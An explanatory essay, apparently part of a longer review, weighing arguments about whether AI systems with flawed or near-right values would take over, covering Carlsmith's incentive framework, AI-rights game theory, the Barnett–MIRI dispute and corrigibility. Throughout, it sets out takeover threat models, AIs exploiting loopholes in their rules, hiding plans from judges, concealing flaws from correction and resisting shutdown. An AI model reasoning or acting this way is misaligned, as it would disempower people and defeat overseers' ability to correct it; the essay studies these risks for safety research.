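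If an AI can take over without risking or giving up anything it values, nearly right values don't remove the incentive. It might regard a human-run future as 99% as good as the best it could arrange, and still take over for the last 1%. Carlsmith thinks the argument could apply even to a very virtuous superintelligence, which would look for a route that broke no law or ethical rule and might then do admirable things with its power. He is using "takeover" more broadly than usual here. Yudkowsky's Sovereign would also end up running everything, so people would no longer be in charge, even if its values were right and they liked the outcome.

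An important exception is an AI that values fairness, legitimacy or a world with many centres of power for their own sake. It would regard ruling without consent as worse than its best benign option, and having many ways to seize power wouldn't change that. Carlsmith suspects that people have this kind of AI in mind when they doubt that a virtuous one would take over. The content of an AI's values therefore matters in this case, even when takeover is easy. But the value that matters is an objection to ruling people, which an AI could have while being wrong about other things humans value, such as art, avoiding boredom or the proper treatment of dogs.

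#### A simple goal with the same result

The case is clearer for a simple goal. Suppose a company wants an AI to make as much diamond as possible, and succeeds in giving it exactly that goal. Diamond can be described briefly as carbon atoms in a particular crystal arrangement. The AI isn't even misaligned, if misalignment means having goals that differ from those its makers intended.

An AI whose only goal was to make diamonds would still have a reason to take over. People want some diamonds for rings and drill bits, but they want to use most of the world's carbon and energy for other things, including their own bodies. A future under human control would contain only a tiny fraction of the diamond that the AI could make by itself, so its *B* is close to 0. Replacing "make diamonds" with a goal that took a million pages to write wouldn't necessarily change the AI's incentive.

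Complexity of value is therefore not necessary for an incentive to take over. It isn't sufficient either, since an AI could have complicated values, differ from people in many ways and still prefer a human-run future to the risks of an attempt. Complexity can make it harder to avoid conflict by building an AI that wants the same future as people do, but the conflict itself comes from the AI wanting something that human control prevents.

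#### Which takeover is available

An AI might not want to take over even if it could do so easily. Carlsmith gives the example of a person who would happily accept a peaceful, prosperous kingdom if given one. If the only way to get the kingdom is to destroy it with nuclear weapons, the person would end up ruling a wasteland. An AI might similarly value control of a working civilisation but have no way to take one over intact.

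The AI might also care about things that a takeover would interrupt. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to spend the next week with their family and to make one paperclip. Conquering the world would require a month away from home, hacking computers and building infrastructure. Even with no moral objection to conquest, this person would do better to stay home and be slightly less sure about the paperclip. The usual reply is that a sufficiently capable AI could have the intact kingdom, or spend the week with its family while it took over. That may be true, but each such reply assumes an even more powerful AI.

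The claim that most possible goals favour takeover also doesn't settle much. Carlsmith borrows a comparison from Ben Garfinkel, who points out that most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car. Engineers still build working cars because they don't arrange the parts at random. Whether AI developers have that much control over what an AI wants is an open empirical question. Yudkowsky's argument about training is a reason to think they don't.

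#### Finding a way round inhibitions

Carlsmith argues that training an AI to follow a few firm rules, such as never lying and never killing anyone, might not stop it from taking over, because an AI with many paths to power can search for one that its rules allow. Its idea of "lying" might not cover a statement that is true but misleading. An AI that refused to kill might design a second AI without that rule. AI researchers call this the nearest unblocked neighbour problem, because an AI blocked from one bad plan can choose the most similar plan still open to it. The son with the Outcome Pump ran into the same problem when he ruled out explosions.

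Developers can't solve the problem by endlessly adding rules. An AI that runs a company has to negotiate, compete and acquire resources, so it needs to object only to the kinds of power that people don't want it to have. That is harder to teach than objecting to all power.

The reply is weaker when an AI has few ways to take over. Suppose it could do so only by breaking into data centres and lying to its operators. Developers would then need it to object to those two things, and penalising obvious cases of hacking and deception during training might be enough. Fairly rough inhibitions could stop an AI with limited options, though they might fail if it became much more capable.

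It is hard to say how often AIs will be in a position to take over easily. Carlsmith thinks it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligence would have a decisive strategic advantage if AI abilities improved very fast. But slightly weaker AIs would already exist by then, some of them at the same company, and people could have used them to improve computer security and watch for suspicious behaviour. Rival companies would also have capable AIs.

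### When takeover is hard

If a takeover attempt might fail, the AI's incentive to try depends partly on how much it stands to gain. Carlsmith thinks the fragility of value affects the incentive through this potential gain. He states fragility as the claim that if two agents' values differ even slightly, a future that one agent pushes as far as possible towards its own values will be worth little by the other's. So if people would find an AI's ideal future nearly worthless, the AI would find people's ideal future nearly worthless too.

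If humans keep control and use superintelligent help to reshape the galaxies as they like, an AI that wants something slightly different may expect to get very little of what it wants. That would put it in the second row of the table, where even a 2% chance of success justifies a takeover attempt. So even a small difference in values can give the AI and humanity a lot to fight over.

For this to happen, humans have to pursue their own values to an extreme, or at least leave very little room for anything else. But people might deliberately stop short of maximizing value, or might care about how things go for others, including AIs. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith also points out that the reasoning applies between people. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians want only to eliminate suffering. They have similar brains, read the same books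 and often agree about everyday cases, but the classical utilitarian's ideal future is full of bliss, while the negative utilitarian's might be empty. Egoists are a simpler case, since Bob wants good things for Bob and Sally wants them for Sally.

Most people with incompatible ideals don't try to seize the world from one another. They couldn't succeed, they would probably go to prison for trying, they think it would be wrong, and they already have much of what they want. Value could still be fragile, but the human case shows that agents can disagree about the ideal future for a very long time without fighting over it, as long as the other factors discourage it.

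#### Satiable, short-term and rule-based values

The paperclip maximiser is a misleading model in one respect, because it values the second galaxy as much as the first. Carlsmith considers an AI that gets 99% of the value available to it from a small amount of resources and needs the galaxies only for the last 1%. People could give this AI nearly everything it wanted while giving up little themselves. Its *B* would be 0.99, so a takeover attempt would make sense only if it were almost certain to succeed.

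An AI can have both kinds of value at once. Carlsmith notes that the part of its values that takes the most resources to satisfy will eventually determine how it uses most of them. But that part need not determine whether the AI will risk what it already has. For example, a person may plan to spend any lottery winnings above the first million on yachts but still be unwilling to risk their house for a ticket.

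Short-term values make fragility less relevant for a different reason. Even if humans eventually build a future that the AI would hate, they won't do so within the period it cares about. An AI that only wants to finish this week's coding project, follow its instructions and get a good rating doesn't care what happens to distant galaxies, and it has little use for power that takes years to acquire. But one long-term concern among many short-term ones may be enough to make takeover attractive, if the AI would give up little by trying.

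Rule-based values don't fit the fragility argument very well, because the argument depends on comparing futures. A rule against deceiving its operators restricts what an AI does now, and doesn't require it to aim for the future with the least deception. The AI could think that humans were going to waste the universe and still refuse to lie to them. How well the rule holds depends on the AI's options, as in the easy case, and on how much it would gain by breaking the rule.

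### Several AIs with different values

Much of the classic argument is about a single AI. If several had to work together to take over, each could expect only a share of control. Suppose that ten AIs would divide control equally and that each values resources in proportion to how much it gets, so *T* falls from 1 to 0.1 for each of them. If inhibitions and failure are both assigned a value of zero, an AI that values the human-run future at 0.2 wouldn't join even if success were certain. One that values it at 0.01 would need a chance of success above 10%, rather than 1%.

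Copies of the same model may avoid this problem if they all want the same thing. But Carlsmith notes that each copy might want power for itself, like clones of a selfish person. AIs from different companies are less likely to go wrong in the same way, though they may share training methods. But people could lose control even if these AIs don't cooperate. For example, people might respond to one company's rogue AI by asking a rival's AI for help. If the rival's AI also stops taking instructions, for its own reasons, people are no better off than if the two AIs had planned it together.

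Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about avoiding a world in which one AI can overpower everyone else. But his hope depends on other powerful AIs keeping any such AI in check, so people would have to rely on those AIs not to join a takeover.

It is less clear that variety would make the future itself more acceptable to an AI that lost. People often feel that a world with many centres of power is safer than one with a single ruler, even if none of the powerful shares their values exactly. Carlsmith has looked for an explanation of this feeling and hasn't found one he thinks is strong. An AI that wants paperclips doesn't gain much if the universe goes to a dozen groups that want staples, thumbtacks and other office supplies.

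Matthew Barnett, in a comment on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, argues that a misaligned AI could ask for the right to own its labour, sell its services and spend the money on a huge number of paperclips. He argues that war would be expensive and might fail, and that other AIs whose goals it threatened would fight back. Even an easy takeover might not be rational, in his view, because the advantage of conquest over compromise may shrink as conquest gets easier. He points out that nearly everyone else on Earth has different values from his, yet they haven't violently disempowered him.

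That last comparison is weaker than it looks, because the rest of the world isn't a single agent with a plan, and most of its members object to murder. It would also gain almost nothing from one man's property, whereas an AI that overthrew humanity would gain everyone's. Still, Barnett is right that the best benign option doesn't have to be obedience. An AI that can trade lawfully may have a *B* well above 0 even if it shares none of its trading partners' aims.

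Another commenter replied that people should also worry about AIs that gain power lawfully. For example, factories that copy themselves across the ocean floor might boil the seas after their owners had persuaded politicians to legalise heat pollution. Barnett considered this a violent outcome that his argument covered, but he conceded that he hadn't addressed people voluntarily and peacefully giving AIs control over time. Such a transfer wouldn't be a takeover in the usual sense, though it could turn out just as badly.

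### Making the benign option better

Carlsmith's framework suggests that people could reduce the danger without changing what AIs want, by credibly promising them a reasonable share of the future. The most detailed recent proposal is Salib and Goldstein's (2026) law review article, *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They argue that a misaligned AI's best benign option is terrible under current law because the AI is its owner's property. If its goals overlap with the owner's by 40%, the owner would want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%, and would have the legal right to do so.

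An AI could have an incentive to take over even if human values aren't fragile. It might be satisfied with a human-run future that included it, but expect people to shut it down. *F* and *B* in the formula are then equal, because the AI is shut down whether it fails or never tries. Any chance of success is worth taking, provided that the AI prefers success to being shut down. Salib and Goldstein think threats of punishment wouldn't deter it for a similar reason, since it already expects the worst.

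They model the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma between humans and AIs, each treated as one player. If neither side attacks, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 instead of the 3,000 they would have had in peace.

#### Rights against shutdown

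One remedy would be a legal right against deletion and reprogramming, though owners could still make an AI work all the time. Salib and Goldstein suppose that under this right an obedient AI gets 1,500 and the humans who exploit it get 3,500. The AI then does better by obeying than by attacking, which would get it 1,000, and humans do better by exploiting it than by leaving it alone, which would get them 3,000.

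This peace would become less safe for humans if they became kinder and stopped exploiting the AI, because the AI could then get 5,000 by attacking them, compared with 3,000 for staying peaceful.

The arrangement also depends on the exact numbers. Suppose a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but no transfer can fix it. An AI needs more than 1,000 to prefer obedience. Giving it that much leaves humans with less than 2,999, so humans would do better to leave the AI alone, and the AI would then attack. The same is true whenever a one-sided attack is worth more than 3,000 but no more than 4,000.

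Even with favourable numbers, the AI might not trust people to keep the promise. Everything it gains from such rights comes at human expense, so people would always be tempted to revoke them. The temptation would grow if people expected the AI to become stronger. Similarly, a rising country knows that a more powerful rival has a reason to attack early if it expects to be overtaken.

#### Trade

Salib and Goldstein prefer to give AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, which corporations already have. They have ordinary bargains in mind. For example, humans might give an AI some computing power to use as it likes, in return for a cure for a deadly cancer. They don't suggest a contract in which the two sides promise not to destroy each other, because nobody would be left to sue after a breach.

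Each bargain leaves both sides better off, so neither has to act against its interests to keep the promise. The bargains are also small enough for courts to enforce, and there can be billions of them. Suppose trade adds 100 a year to the 3,000 that each side gets from peace. After 20 years, peace is worth as much as the 5,000 from a surprise attack, and more after that. The AI has to be patient enough to care about those later years. In human history, too, countries that trade a lot with each other may be less likely to go to war.

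Trade may not remove the danger completely. If it raises only the value of mutual peace, a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking first. Peace and war are then both stable outcomes, and each side needs a reason to believe that the other will choose peace. Settled law might provide that reason by giving millions of people and AIs the same expectations.

Another commenter on Carlsmith's post was much more pessimistic about deals. He expected AIs to share almost no values with people, and he didn't think people could commit to sharing the future with an AI that had cooperated. He also thought such an AI would look for plans that seemed harmless but gradually shifted the balance of power in its favour. Trade could give it the means to do this. Salib and Goldstein discuss the worry that AIs would use contract rights to empower themselves, and argue that the rights would still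 do more good than harm. They add that an AI with property has something to lose, so fines and other penalties would have some effect on it.

Their proposal concerns moderately powerful AIs, which have some chance of defeating humanity but would run a serious risk by trying. They accept that a much stronger AI might need nothing from people, but hope that comparative advantage makes this point further off than it seems. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs one, since an hour spent typing is an hour not spent on surgery. Likewise, an AI better than people at everything might still pay them to do its less valuable work.

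Comparative advantage explains why an AI would gain more by trading with people than by ignoring them. It doesn't show that the AI would gain more by trading than by taking people's land and energy to run more machines, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to do. If seizing these resources is risky, the profits from trade may be enough to keep the AI from trying. An AI that could seize them without risk would hold back only if trade were worth at least as much to it as owning everything.

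## The view that human values need not be written down

An AI that could seize the world's resources without risk would still have no reason to do so if it wanted the future that people want, or if it let people correct it whenever they disagreed. Yudkowsky thinks both kinds of AI are too hard to build, the first because human values are complex. But people often get machines to do things that nobody can specify in full. No programmer could write an exact rule for which photographs contain a cat, yet a program can learn to recognise cats from examples. MIRI itself made this comparison in its research agenda and concluded that an AI would have to learn what its operators want. So both sides agree that nobody will write out human values by hand, but they disagree about how much of the problem remains once a machine has learned them.

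### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, was evidence that part of alignment is easier than MIRI had expected. He rejects the cruder claim that MIRI had expected a superintelligence to misunderstand human values. Yudkowsky's 2024 note also objects to that claim.

Barnett's own claim is about value specification, which means producing a usable function or description that ranks outcomes as humans would. An AI could understand human values without giving anyone such a function, because it might lie about what it knew or keep quiet. Barnett wants people to be able to describe an outcome and get a verdict they can use in a computer program. He thinks GPT-4 comes close. It usually gives sensible answers to moral questions and does what users meant rather than what they literally typed. Barnett puts its judgment near that of an average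 person, at least for outcomes described in text, and he expected later models to close most of the gap.

He therefore separates specifying a function from getting an AI to care about maximising it, and argues that MIRI used to present both as hard. For example, in a 2017 talk Soares discussed the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this a fairly realistic depiction of AI, and the first difficulty he named was that Mickey's instruction left out other things Mickey cared about. A language model can now point out that Mickey wouldn't want a flood.

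Barnett thinks the complexity of human values shows only that an AI has to learn them, which rules out some very naive approaches. He infers little from it about how hard alignment is for systems that learn from vast amounts of human writing. He doesn't conclude that alignment is easy, because developers would still have to get an AI to care about those values, supervise work that people can't easily check, and avoid catastrophic bugs.

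The historical dispute is hard to settle because MIRI's old texts support both readings. The research agenda that discussed cats also warned that an AI clever enough to work out the intended goal would still have to be built to pursue it. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues conceded that the two of them hadn't expected AI to get so good at language so early, and that this had changed some of their views. Barnett suspects that MIRI expected machines to understand language only just before they matched people at everything else, which would have been too late to help. The timing probably matters more than who predicted what, because a reliable judge of outcomes is much more useful if people have it while their AIs are still weak enough to control.

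### Prediction and preference

Yudkowsky replied that the hard part is shaping what an AI prefers, a point he repeated later in his note on the wish essay. He compared GPT-4's good answers to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. If such a machine could be built, it might well contain ball bearings, but improving them doesn't bring anyone closer to building it.

On this account, developers have only an unreliable way of shaping an AI's preferences, and complexity makes the task harder because human values contain a lot of information that must all be transferred correctly. Suppose, for illustration, that each independent part of a goal has a 99% chance of being transferred correctly. A goal with 100 parts would then be transferred without error about 37% of the time, and a goal with 1,000 parts about once in 23,000 attempts. This calculation assumes that errors are independent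 and that nobody finds and repairs them. It also counts any error as a failure, which is reasonable only if values are fragile as well as complex.

Barnett's critics also argued that experience corrects mistaken beliefs but not wrong goals. One defender of MIRI imagined developers who want an AI to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe. The AI accidentally comes to want digits of pi instead, but it makes diamond for now because that is what its developers want to see. Its behaviour in training is perfect, so training does nothing to change its goal. The defender added that an AI with half of human values is under no particular pressure to acquire the rest.

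A critic answered that developers decide what training rewards, so they can create the pressure to learn the details of human values themselves. An AI might at first learn never to lie, without learning that it is acceptable to lie to Nazis who are looking for someone. If the training examples include such cases, the AI will score badly on them and learn a more refined rule, much as a robot learns to stumble forward before it learns to walk.

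This is a good reply about the details of moral behaviour, but it doesn't address the AI that wants digits of pi, which would learn the exception about Nazis just as readily. That example, though, assumes the AI already has a stray long-term goal and is already planning around its own training. It shows that training wouldn't remove such a goal, but not that training would produce one.

Another critic questioned whether the distinction between predicting and preferring is clear enough to support the argument. When a language model answers a request for help, predicting a helpful reply and giving one are nearly the same act. To say that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences is to make a claim about its internal workings, and the critic asked what evidence there was for it. One reader sympathetic to MIRI granted that current models do care about people's preferences in some sense. He doubted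 that they cared about nothing else, or that they would keep caring if developers made them far more capable and left them running for a long time.

### Pointing to a judge

Barnett answers the argument about information by suggesting that the AI may not need to absorb human values piece by piece. If a reliable judge of outcomes exists, the AI's goal can simply be to do what the judge rates highly. One commenter summarised the idea as a short piece of code that queries GPT about what is good, and Barnett accepted the summary. Early writing associated with MIRI had similarly observed that a rule for learning human values might be much shorter than the values themselves, but added that, as of 2017, every formal proposal for such a rule had quickly failed.

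A reply on MIRI's behalf was that "dial a random number and ask whoever answers what's good" is also a very short instruction. Nobody thinks it solves alignment. Anyone who finds GPT-4 reassuring therefore has to explain how developers would use it to make a powerful AI safe, and the shortness of the instruction does not explain this.

The comparison underrates the language model in some ways. A stranger on the telephone wouldn't know the background to the question, would take far too long to consult about every decision, and would be much less intelligent than a superintelligence asking for advice. A language model that was part of the AI could draw on everything the AI knew and assess each step of a plan as the AI made it. That would make it a much better adviser than the stranger, but the AI would still have to want to follow its advice.

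Yudkowsky raised a further problem in 2024, in the comments on *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. Developers can't connect an abstract function to an AI, so they need something physical that carries it out, such as a person who presses a button or a piece of software. If they use a person, the AI has an incentive to manipulate or replace her, just as an AI that maximises human ratings does. If they use software, the AI could search for outcomes that the software wrongly rates as wonderful.

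Barnett expects people to stay in control of the judge because checking work is usually easier than producing it, and because people could use other software, with no goals of its own, to help them check. He is probably right about many kinds of work. For example, a reader can find a gap in a proof without being able to prove the theorem. But the argument gets weaker as the AI gets more capable, and Barnett considers supervising superhuman systems an unsolved problem.

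Someone else in the 2024 discussion compared the situation to growing meat in a vat. A biologist wants a cow cell that will multiply for a year and turn into good meat, which she estimates will take about 500 genetic changes. A colleague tells her that a new paper gives a formula for scoring any genome on this trait. She can now describe her target briefly, as the genome with the top score. But she has no method for making 500 precise changes to a cell, so she is not much closer to having the meat.

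The comparison is fair if developers have no way to use what an AI knows to direct what it does. One reader objected that this was the situation in 2008 but no longer is, because researchers now have several plausible plans for steering an AI using concepts it has already learned. None of these plans has yet been tried on an AI much more capable than the people using it.

### Complexity relative to what the AI knows

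A description can be shorter when its reader already knows more. A visitor needs a street map to find a meeting place that a local could find from the words "outside the old bakery". Similarly, a goal such as "what people would want" might take an enormous amount of information to specify for a machine with no information about the world, and very little for one that already had a detailed picture of the world and the people in it. AI researchers call that picture a world model.

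This seems to favour Barnett, but one commenter pointed out that a better world model makes every goal easier to describe, including those nobody wants. The commenter's argument assumes that an AI tends to learn the simplest goal that fits its training. If so, whether it learns the intended goal depends on how simple that goal is compared with its rivals.

Suppose that each extra bit needed to describe a goal halves the chance that training will produce it. If human values take 1,000 bits to describe and a rival goal takes 990, the rival is 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, times as likely. If the AI has a much better world model that cuts these descriptions to 30 and 20 bits, the rival is still 1,024 times as likely, because its description is still 10 bits shorter. A better world model makes human values more likely relative to the rival only if it shortens their description by more bits than it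 shortens the rival's.

The number of competing goals also matters, because an AI with almost any long-term goal might behave well during training, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. If 1,000 such goals were each as simple as human values, training would produce human values about once in a thousand times. The commenter doesn't claim to know how the real goals compare. He thinks the success of language models is some evidence that a goal of pure prediction is simple, perhaps simpler than human values. He isn't sure whether it is also simpler than the goals of an AI that is only pretending to share human values.

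A different commenter noticed that this argument makes the complexity of human values almost irrelevant. If an AI's goal is drawn at random, with shorter descriptions more likely, even a 30-bit goal has only about one chance in a billion, so developers would almost certainly fail even if human values were very simple. Complexity matters only when developers have partial control. If they can settle 20 bits of an AI's goal and the rest is luck, they can reliably produce a 20-bit goal, but a 30-bit goal still has only one chance in 1,024. The dispute about the importance of complexity therefore depends on how much control developers have, which nobody has measured.

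Even then, values may not be the most complicated thing that an AI has to learn. A third commenter considered the possibility that once training demands complicated enough behaviour, it starts to produce AIs that only pretend to cooperate. The risk would then depend on the most complicated task the AI had to learn, and designing molecular machines is probably more complicated than ordinary decency. For as long as people had power over it, such an AI would rescue a mother from a burning building exactly as her son wished, rather than blowing her out of it. If it later seized control, the cause would not be her son's failure to describe what he wanted.

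### Ordinary judgments and idealised ones

The two sides also mean different things by "human values". Barnett usually means the judgments people give when asked. MIRI tends to mean what people would want on full reflection, which Yudkowsky calls humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. A language model can supply ordinary judgments by imitating the people who wrote its training text. To work out what people would want on full reflection, it might need moral ideas that nobody has had yet, which could be as hard to find as new scientific discoveries.

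Soares gave the example of a woman in labour whose friend's car has a flat tyre. GPT-4 can answer that the friend should call an ambulance. But Soares thinks the hard part of specifying values is finding a concept that stays good when a superintelligence pushes the world as far as possible towards it. He doesn't think ordinary people can do this either, at least not directly, so matching an average person's judgment isn't enough. He worries that value is fragile, so that a judge could agree with people about every case they have ever considered and still be badly wrong about which possible future is best.

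He would rather have the AI refer to what people themselves would conclude after careful reflection. He thinks relying on GPT's prediction of their conclusions is riskier, because slight mistakes about how people reflect could lead to a very different result. But he also said that some indirect method like this is probably the right solution, and that choosing what an AI should aim for is less than a fifth of the alignment problem. He thinks most of the difficulty is in getting an AI to aim at anything in particular.

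Barnett thinks this standard is too high and that MIRI didn't apply it consistently. The son with the Outcome Pump needed a device that shared his judgments, and he could have recognised a bad rescue without years of reflection. Yudkowsky had also recommended starting with an AI that does one limited task, such as curing cancer without killing the patients. The same body of writing called even this "insanely difficult", partly because developers would have to explain to the AI which side effects were acceptable. GPT-4 seems to be real progress on that part of the problem. Barnett's standard looks right for a limited task, but Soares has reason to ask for more from an AI that would reshape the whole future.

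Ordinary human values are enough to judge takeover, unlike the cases that require idealised values. Almost everyone would condemn a machine that disempowered humanity, and so would any judge as good as an average person. An AI that really aimed at the verdicts of Barnett's judge would therefore have a strong objection to seizing power, even if it made mistakes about how to fill a galaxy. MIRI would reply that an AI can know that people condemn coups without sharing their objection, and that this knowledge would help it hide its plans.

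### Corrigibility as a simpler target

Developers could also avoid the complexity of human values by building a corrigible AI, which doesn't need to have those values. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the method of training AIs on human feedback, has argued since 2017 that corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction. On this view, developers don't have to make an AI exactly corrigible at the start, because an AI that is close enough will become more so, just as a ball released anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom.

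The process Christiano describes begins with an AI that is mostly trying to help its supervisors but misunderstands them in some ways. The supervisors want to know about its mistakes and be able to fix them, so an AI that is trying to help will point out the mistakes it notices and won't resist being changed. The next version is closer to what they intended and better at finding the errors that remain. MIRI's defender thinks human values lack this kind of pull towards the target. If Christiano is right, developers only have to start with an AI close enough to the target for this process to work.

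Instrumental convergence is a reason to think that a mostly helpful AI would protect its remaining flaws instead of helping to correct them. Suppose an AI mostly wants to help but also has a slight, long-term wish for paperclips. It can foresee that its supervisors would remove the wish if they found it, which would be a loss by its present goals. It might therefore report every fault except that one. Yudkowsky makes the same point with his comparison to training an AI to answer 555.

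Yudkowsky separately objects that an AI can be good at learning values without being corrigible, if it accepts correction only because it is unsure what people want. As such an AI learns more about people, it has less need to ask them. Once it has learned everything that their reactions could teach it, it may have no further reason to let them switch it off. If its picture of their values is still slightly wrong by then, they can no longer fix it.

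Christiano answers that these incentives belong to agents with long-term projects of their own. An AI that only wants to act as its supervisors would like it to act has no separate project to protect. The supervisors want to stay in charge, so helping them includes keeping them in charge, and instrumental convergence starts to work in their favour. In Carlsmith's terms, this AI's best benign option is close to its best possible outcome, because accepting correction is part of what it wants. This answer is convincing for an AI that is already well inside the bowl, but it leaves open how wide the bowl is and whether training on long and difficult tasks would push an AI out of it.

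Corrigibility may also be less simple than it sounds. An AI that has to preserve its off switch could keep the switch working but change its label, or persuade its operators never to use it. To rule this out, developers need the AI to distinguish manipulation from honest advice, which takes a good deal of human judgment. Barnett's point about language models helps, because they were trained on a lot of text about what people regard as manipulation. Developers then have to get the AI to care about one fairly complicated idea, which is still much less than everything people value.

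Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, proposed in 2024 that developers should train an AI to be corrigible and give it no other final goal. He argues that any additional goal, even a kind one, gives the AI something that correction might take away. However, a purely corrigible AI would also serve a tyrant, so its safety would depend entirely on who supervised it. Whoever controlled such an AI could use it to take away people's freedom, even if the AI itself never tried to take over.

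### Values written in prose

In 2013 Rob Bensinger of MIRI considered the suggestion that developers could tell a young AI to adopt good values as soon as it was clever enough to understand them. He replied that someone would have to turn that instruction into code, because nothing in the machine would already understand the words. That was a sensible answer in 2013, but developers now do something quite close to what he ruled out. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model criticises its own answers according to a list of principles in ordinary English, rewrites them, and then trains on the improved versions. The model uses its own grasp of English to apply the principles, whereas Bensinger expected that a programmer would have to translate such instructions into code.

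Anthropic and OpenAI have both published long documents describing how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec covers, for example, whose instructions a model should follow when instructions conflict. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models describes the character and values the company hopes Claude will have, and explains the reasons for them. These documents are much too short to be complete statements of human values. The companies rely on the model to understand what honesty is, for instance, and to apply it to cases the documents don't mention.

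Anthropic combines both ways of getting around complexity. In its constitution, it asks Claude to have good values but, for now, to put a higher priority on not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI, because training is imperfect and might give a model bad values without anyone, including the model, noticing. Harms would presumably worry that the good values will sometimes conflict with the oversight. Anthropic is betting that good values will protect against a failure of oversight, and oversight against a failure of values.

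These documents seem to strengthen Barnett's claim that people can specify values without writing them out in full. They don't help answer Yudkowsky's question about what an AI ends up wanting, because a company can publish an excellent description of a character and still fail to produce an AI that has it.

### Whether alignment happens by default

By late 2025 some researchers were arguing that ordinary training methods would probably produce aligned AI without any breakthrough. An exchange on LessWrong that November began with *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a document for Anthropic staff. The post describes most current language models as pretty well aligned, and calls the choice between the extrapolated volition of Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, and that of a median human a close one. This is remarkable because MIRI introduced extrapolated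 volition as a standard when ordinary moral judgment seemed inadequate. But it is one person's impression, and nobody knows how to work out the extrapolated volition of either.

The author doesn't expect this to last without more work. He thinks most of the difficult parts of the problem are still ahead, when AIs do work that people can't check and developers train them to pursue goals over long periods.

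In a long reply, one writer disputed the idea that researchers have learned little about the difficult parts. He argues that earlier pessimists expected intelligence to look like ruthless optimisation, but the systems companies built resemble people, or crowds of people. He thinks this failed prediction should lower everyone's confidence in the pessimists' model. He agrees that training AIs for long tasks will make them more single-minded, but he doesn't think the effect will be strong enough to overcome what he calls the "huge size of the goodness target".

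On this view, a language model first learns to imitate human writers, many of whom are decent people, so later training has to select and strengthen a good character that is already available. The usual argument from complexity instead treats goals as if they came from a random draw, which would make human values a tiny target. The view also relies on other safeguards. Developers could use one generation of aligned models to help train the next, train away any malicious characters they find, and monitor both a model's internal activity and the reasoning it writes before answering.

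On this view, developers are better placed to shape what an AI cares about than evolution was with humans. Natural selection couldn't make early humans care about spreading their genes, because they had no concept of a gene. A language model has concepts of honesty, consent and human welfare before developers begin to shape its behaviour. Having these concepts doesn't guarantee that the model will be motivated by them. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that training will instead leave AIs with a tangle of strange drives that happen to produce good scores. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, an essay from the same period, grants that this fear has real force but finds it less worrying than they do.

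If alignment does happen by default, takeover becomes unlikely because an AI with a recognisably decent character would object to overthrowing people, even without a complete account of human values. The original post's author could accept this about the models he had seen and still fear their successors, because a few months of training on long, competitive tasks might teach an AI to value winning more than anything it had learned from human writing. Yudkowsky would add that such an AI could still give excellent answers to moral questions. Its makers would have a good judge of outcomes, but the AI would know which plans to hide from that judge.

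## The view that misaligned goals rarely justify seizing power

An AI has something to hide from its judge only if it is planning something that people would condemn. The worst such plan would be to permanently disempower humanity, and David Thorstad doubts that anyone has given a strong reason to expect advanced AIs to plan this. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, he accepts that power is useful for many goals and that AIs will probably be misaligned to some degree, but he argues that these two claims are far from enough to show that AIs would take over.

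### Useful, pursued, and pursued at any cost

Thorstad adds a third claim to Goal Realization (power would help agents achieve many goals) and Goal Pursuit (many agents would be likely to pursue power). This claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its own power, with catastrophic results.

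Thorstad uses money to illustrate that people can find something useful without being willing to seize it. Money would help him with many of his goals, and he hopes to receive his salary every month. But he wouldn't rob a bank, even if he were sure of getting away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Similarly, hardly anyone tries to rule the world, and he thinks this is partly because most people don't find the prospect attractive, not only because they expect to fail.

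Goal Realization is about one goal at a time, but an agent usually has several and may refuse to sacrifice the rest for one of them. Carlsmith's five factors allow for this too. Many later authors nevertheless define instrumental convergence as Goal Realization and then use it to predict what AIs will do. Even Goal Realization may need more work than it usually gets. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to promote a goal, and examines whether existing philosophical accounts are adequate for that argument.

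Only Catastrophic Goal Pursuit would take the argument as far as takeover, so Thorstad looks for an argument that supports it.

### How wrong the goals would have to be

The most common is what he calls the argument from misalignment. Its first premise is that people will soon build and deploy many misaligned AI agents. Its second is that misaligned agents would probably pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity.

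Thorstad objects that no single meaning of "misaligned" makes both premises plausible. If an AI that slightly overvalues green tea counts as misaligned, the first premise is almost certainly true, but such a small fault gives the AI no reason to seize power. The second premise is plausible only if the fault is much more serious, and Thorstad describes two that would be serious enough. In catastrophic underweighting, an AI considers human disempowerment much less bad than it should. In rapid swamping, an AI cares so much about something else that an achievable amount of it outweighs the badness of disempowerment.

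Suppose an AI should count disempowering humanity as a loss of 1,000,000 units. An AI that underweights this loss, counting it as only 10, might take over for almost any reason. Another AI might count the full 1,000,000 but see a way to gain 5,000,000 units of something else by taking over. It would then take over even though it regretted what it did to people.

The complexity of human values doesn't make catastrophic underweighting especially likely. If human values have 1,000 parts and an AI fails to learn ten of them at random, any particular part has a 1% chance of being missing. An objection to disempowering people probably draws on several parts, including concern for life, freedom and fairness, so the AI could lose one of them and still object. But errors in training may not be random, and an error that weakened all these concerns together would be much more dangerous.

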